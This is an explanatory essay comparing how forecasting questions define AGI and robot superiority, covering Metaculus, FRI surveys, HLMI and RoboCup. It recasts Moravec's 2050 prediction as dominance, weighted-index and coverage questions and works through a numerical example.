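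A system could meet every criterion in either question and still be worse than a good mathematician, programmer or model-maker at their own work, so neither question tests whether machines are superior to people. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, someone on Manifold asked whether they would be willing to call the system that passes the harder test AGI. The market gave a 76 per cent chance that they would not, but the figure means little because very few people had traded in it.

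### Professionals and top experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with the best forecasting records, defines AGI in a way that concerns superiority more directly. AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert's median forecast for the year was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

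The even chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI happens at all. With an 80 per cent chance that it does, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 per cent. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75 per cent chance by 2065, or 60 per cent overall. Interpolating between the two years puts the overall chance at 50 per cent in about 2057. This calculation combines medians from different answers, so it is only approximate, but it shows that 2050 isn't an even-odds date for AGI.

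FRI's definition of AGI requires AI to handle at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every occupation. An AI that met this standard for lawyers, accountants and programmers but handled only 89 per cent of a museum curator's non-physical tasks would not qualify. A footnote in the same post instead describes AGI as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher human benchmark but doesn't require success in every occupation, so an AI that fell short as a curator might still qualify.

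FRI's date of 2050 is eight years later than the latest HLMI date, even though HLMI is harder to meet in that it includes physical work, covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people. FRI is more demanding mainly because it specifies very good professionals, while HLMI refers only to "human workers". FRI also requires a majority of the panel to agree, and experts may take years to agree on something that has already happened. The dates come from different people, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

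Forecasts based on looser definitions give much earlier dates. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside their original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 per cent said that AGI in this sense already existed, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The poll is small, and its respondents do not necessarily disagree with FRI's experts about what AI can do, because "a wide range" could be much less than 90 per cent of the tasks in every office job.

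The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, defines superintelligence as a machine whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. This improves on most other definitions, which require machines to be "better" or "much better" without giving a margin, although the margin can depend on the units used to measure performance.

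A race is the simplest example of this, although the definition covers only mental tasks. Suppose the median professional sprinter runs 100 metres in 10.10 seconds. Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 is 0.52 seconds faster, so a machine with twice that lead over Bolt would have to run 8.54. Tiangong Ultra's 8.64 is too slow. If we compare average speeds instead, Bolt's lead is 0.54 metres per second and the machine would have to average 11.51, so Tiangong Ultra passes with 11.57. Seconds and metres per second are equally sensible units for a race, and many mental tasks, such as giving legal advice, have no agreed unit.

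### Football in 2050

The best-known target for robot bodies is a football match. RoboCup, an international robotics competition, aims for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the winners of the most recent World Cup under FIFA's official rules by the middle of the century. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026* (2026) traces the goal back to 1997. It is an ambition rather than a forecast, and RoboCup's president, Peter Stone, told the BBC that he wouldn't bet much on it or against it, according to BBC's *Can football-playing robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050?*

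This goal is much easier to judge than "surpass humans physically" because it specifies the opponents, the kind of robot, the rules and roughly the deadline, and a single match would decide the result. Some details are still open. If both tournaments keep to their four-year cycles, the most recent World Cup at the start of 2050 will be the women's tournament of 2047, though RoboCup presumably means the men's. Football's rules also restrict the electronic equipment that players may wear. The organisers would have to waive that rule for robots, and the human players would probably want new limits on how heavy and hard a robot could be.

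A single match is also weak evidence of which team is better, because football has so few goals. Suppose the robots averaged one goal per match and the champions two, with goals coming at random times. The robots would still win about 18 per cent of matches within the 90 minutes. Over five matches, their chance of winning at least once would be about 63 per cent, despite being clearly worse than the champions. The goal set for the robots requires only one win, though a best-of-seven series would be a fairer test.

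Even a convincing win would show very little about whether robots' bodies are superior to humans' in general. The robots might win by outrunning every defender, as sprinting robots could already do in a straight line in 2026, and still be unable to dress a child or carry a sofa upstairs. RoboCup describes the match as a landmark for robotics and accepts that building a football robot would not by itself have much social or economic impact.

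The table sets out how each question settles the five choices.

| Question | Tasks | Humans | Machines | Rule | Conditions and cost | Physical work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | All | "Human workers" | Any, unaided | Better at all | Cheaper than people | Yes | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | All occupations | "Human workers" | Any, unaided | Better at all | Cheaper than people | Yes | 2098 |
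| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests | Typical college-educated adult | One system | Pass all four | No cost limit | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general | Four tests | "At least some humans" | One system | Pass all four | No cost limit | One model car | October 2032 |
| FRI | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical jobs | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | One system on sale | Better at 90% of tasks in every job | Up to five times human cost | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
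| RoboCup | One football match | World Cup winners | A team of humanoids | Win | FIFA rules | Football only | 2050 (goal) |

HLMI and full automation cover all human work but don't specify which humans the machines are compared with. The Metaculus questions and the football match are more exact but test only a few abilities. None of the six would settle whether robots had surpassed humans physically and mentally, so forecasters would have to write new questions to test that prediction.

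### Moravec's sentence as three questions

The prediction that robots will "surpass humans physically and mentally by 2050" becomes three different questions, depending on whether we combine task results by dominance, a weighted index or a coverage threshold. If all three questions use the same tasks, population, machine, conditions and judge, any difference between the answers comes from the rule for combining results.

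1. *Tasks.* In 2027 the judge draws 50 mainly mental and 50 mainly physical tasks at random from O\*NET. The list is public, but the particular problems are secret, so that robot makers can't practise on them.
2. *Population.* For each task, the standard is the median of 200 people who do it for a living. The judge tests them in 2027, because by 2050 there may be nobody left who does some of these tasks for pay.
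3. *Machine.* One robot, of a model that anyone can buy, does all 100 tasks. Nobody may steer it, repair it or change its parts during the test.
4. *Conditions.* The robot works in ordinary homes and workplaces, with the same materials, time and sources of information as the people had. There is no limit on its price, because the prediction concerns ability.
5. *Judge.* A standards body that sells no robots runs the test by the end of 2050. It publishes every attempt, and where possible its markers don't know whether a person or a robot did the work.

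The score for each task is the amount of acceptable work done in the time allowed, on a scale where the median person scores 100. No score can exceed 200, so one very high score can't make up for many failures, as the robots' high jump nearly did in the decathlon. Scores from 95 to 105 count as equal to the median person's. Without this margin, chance errors would make dominance almost impossible to establish. A robot that was really better at every task, and had a 99 per cent chance of scoring ahead on each, would come out ahead on all 100 tasks only 37 per cent of the time.

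The three questions are then:

- *Dominance:* will the robot score at least 95 on every task, and above 105 on at least one mental and one physical task?
- *Weighted index:* will its average score be above 105 on the mental tasks and also on the physical tasks, with each task weighted by the wages that employers paid for it in 2027?
- *Coverage threshold:* will it score above 105 on at least 90 per cent of the mental tasks and 90 per cent of the physical tasks?

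Now imagine that the best robot on sale in 2050 gets these results.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Share of mental or physical wages | Robot's score on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning people's trust | 2 mental | 4% | 70 |
| Other mental tasks | 48 mental | 96% | 180 |
| Handling soft or slippery things | 10 physical | 25% | 40 |
| Other physical tasks | 40 physical | 75% | 130 |

The answer to the dominance question is no, because the robot is worse than the median person at 12 tasks. The answer to the index question is yes, because the robot averages 175.6 on mental tasks (0.96 × 180 + 0.04 × 70) and 107.5 on physical tasks (0.75 × 130 + 0.25 × 40). The answer to the coverage question is no, because the robot is better at 96 per cent of the mental tasks but only 80 per cent of the physical ones. If the threshold were "most" instead of 90 per cent, the answer would be yes.

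The index result is also close. The physical average would fall below 105 if soft and slippery things made up more than about 28 per cent of physical wages, instead of 25. That could happen if the judge counted cooking as mainly physical rather than mainly mental, even if the robot stayed the same.

Changing the population the robot is compared with could matter more than changing the rule. Suppose the best person at each physical task scores 140. If the robot were compared with these people instead of the median worker, it would lose all 50 physical tasks, and the answer to all three questions would be no.

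Moravec's 1999 prediction that robots would outperform us in "any conceivable area" is closest to the dominance question, so this robot would not fulfil it. The magazine's sentence doesn't specify a rule for the comparison, so a reader in 2050 could use the same results to argue that it had or hadn't come true.
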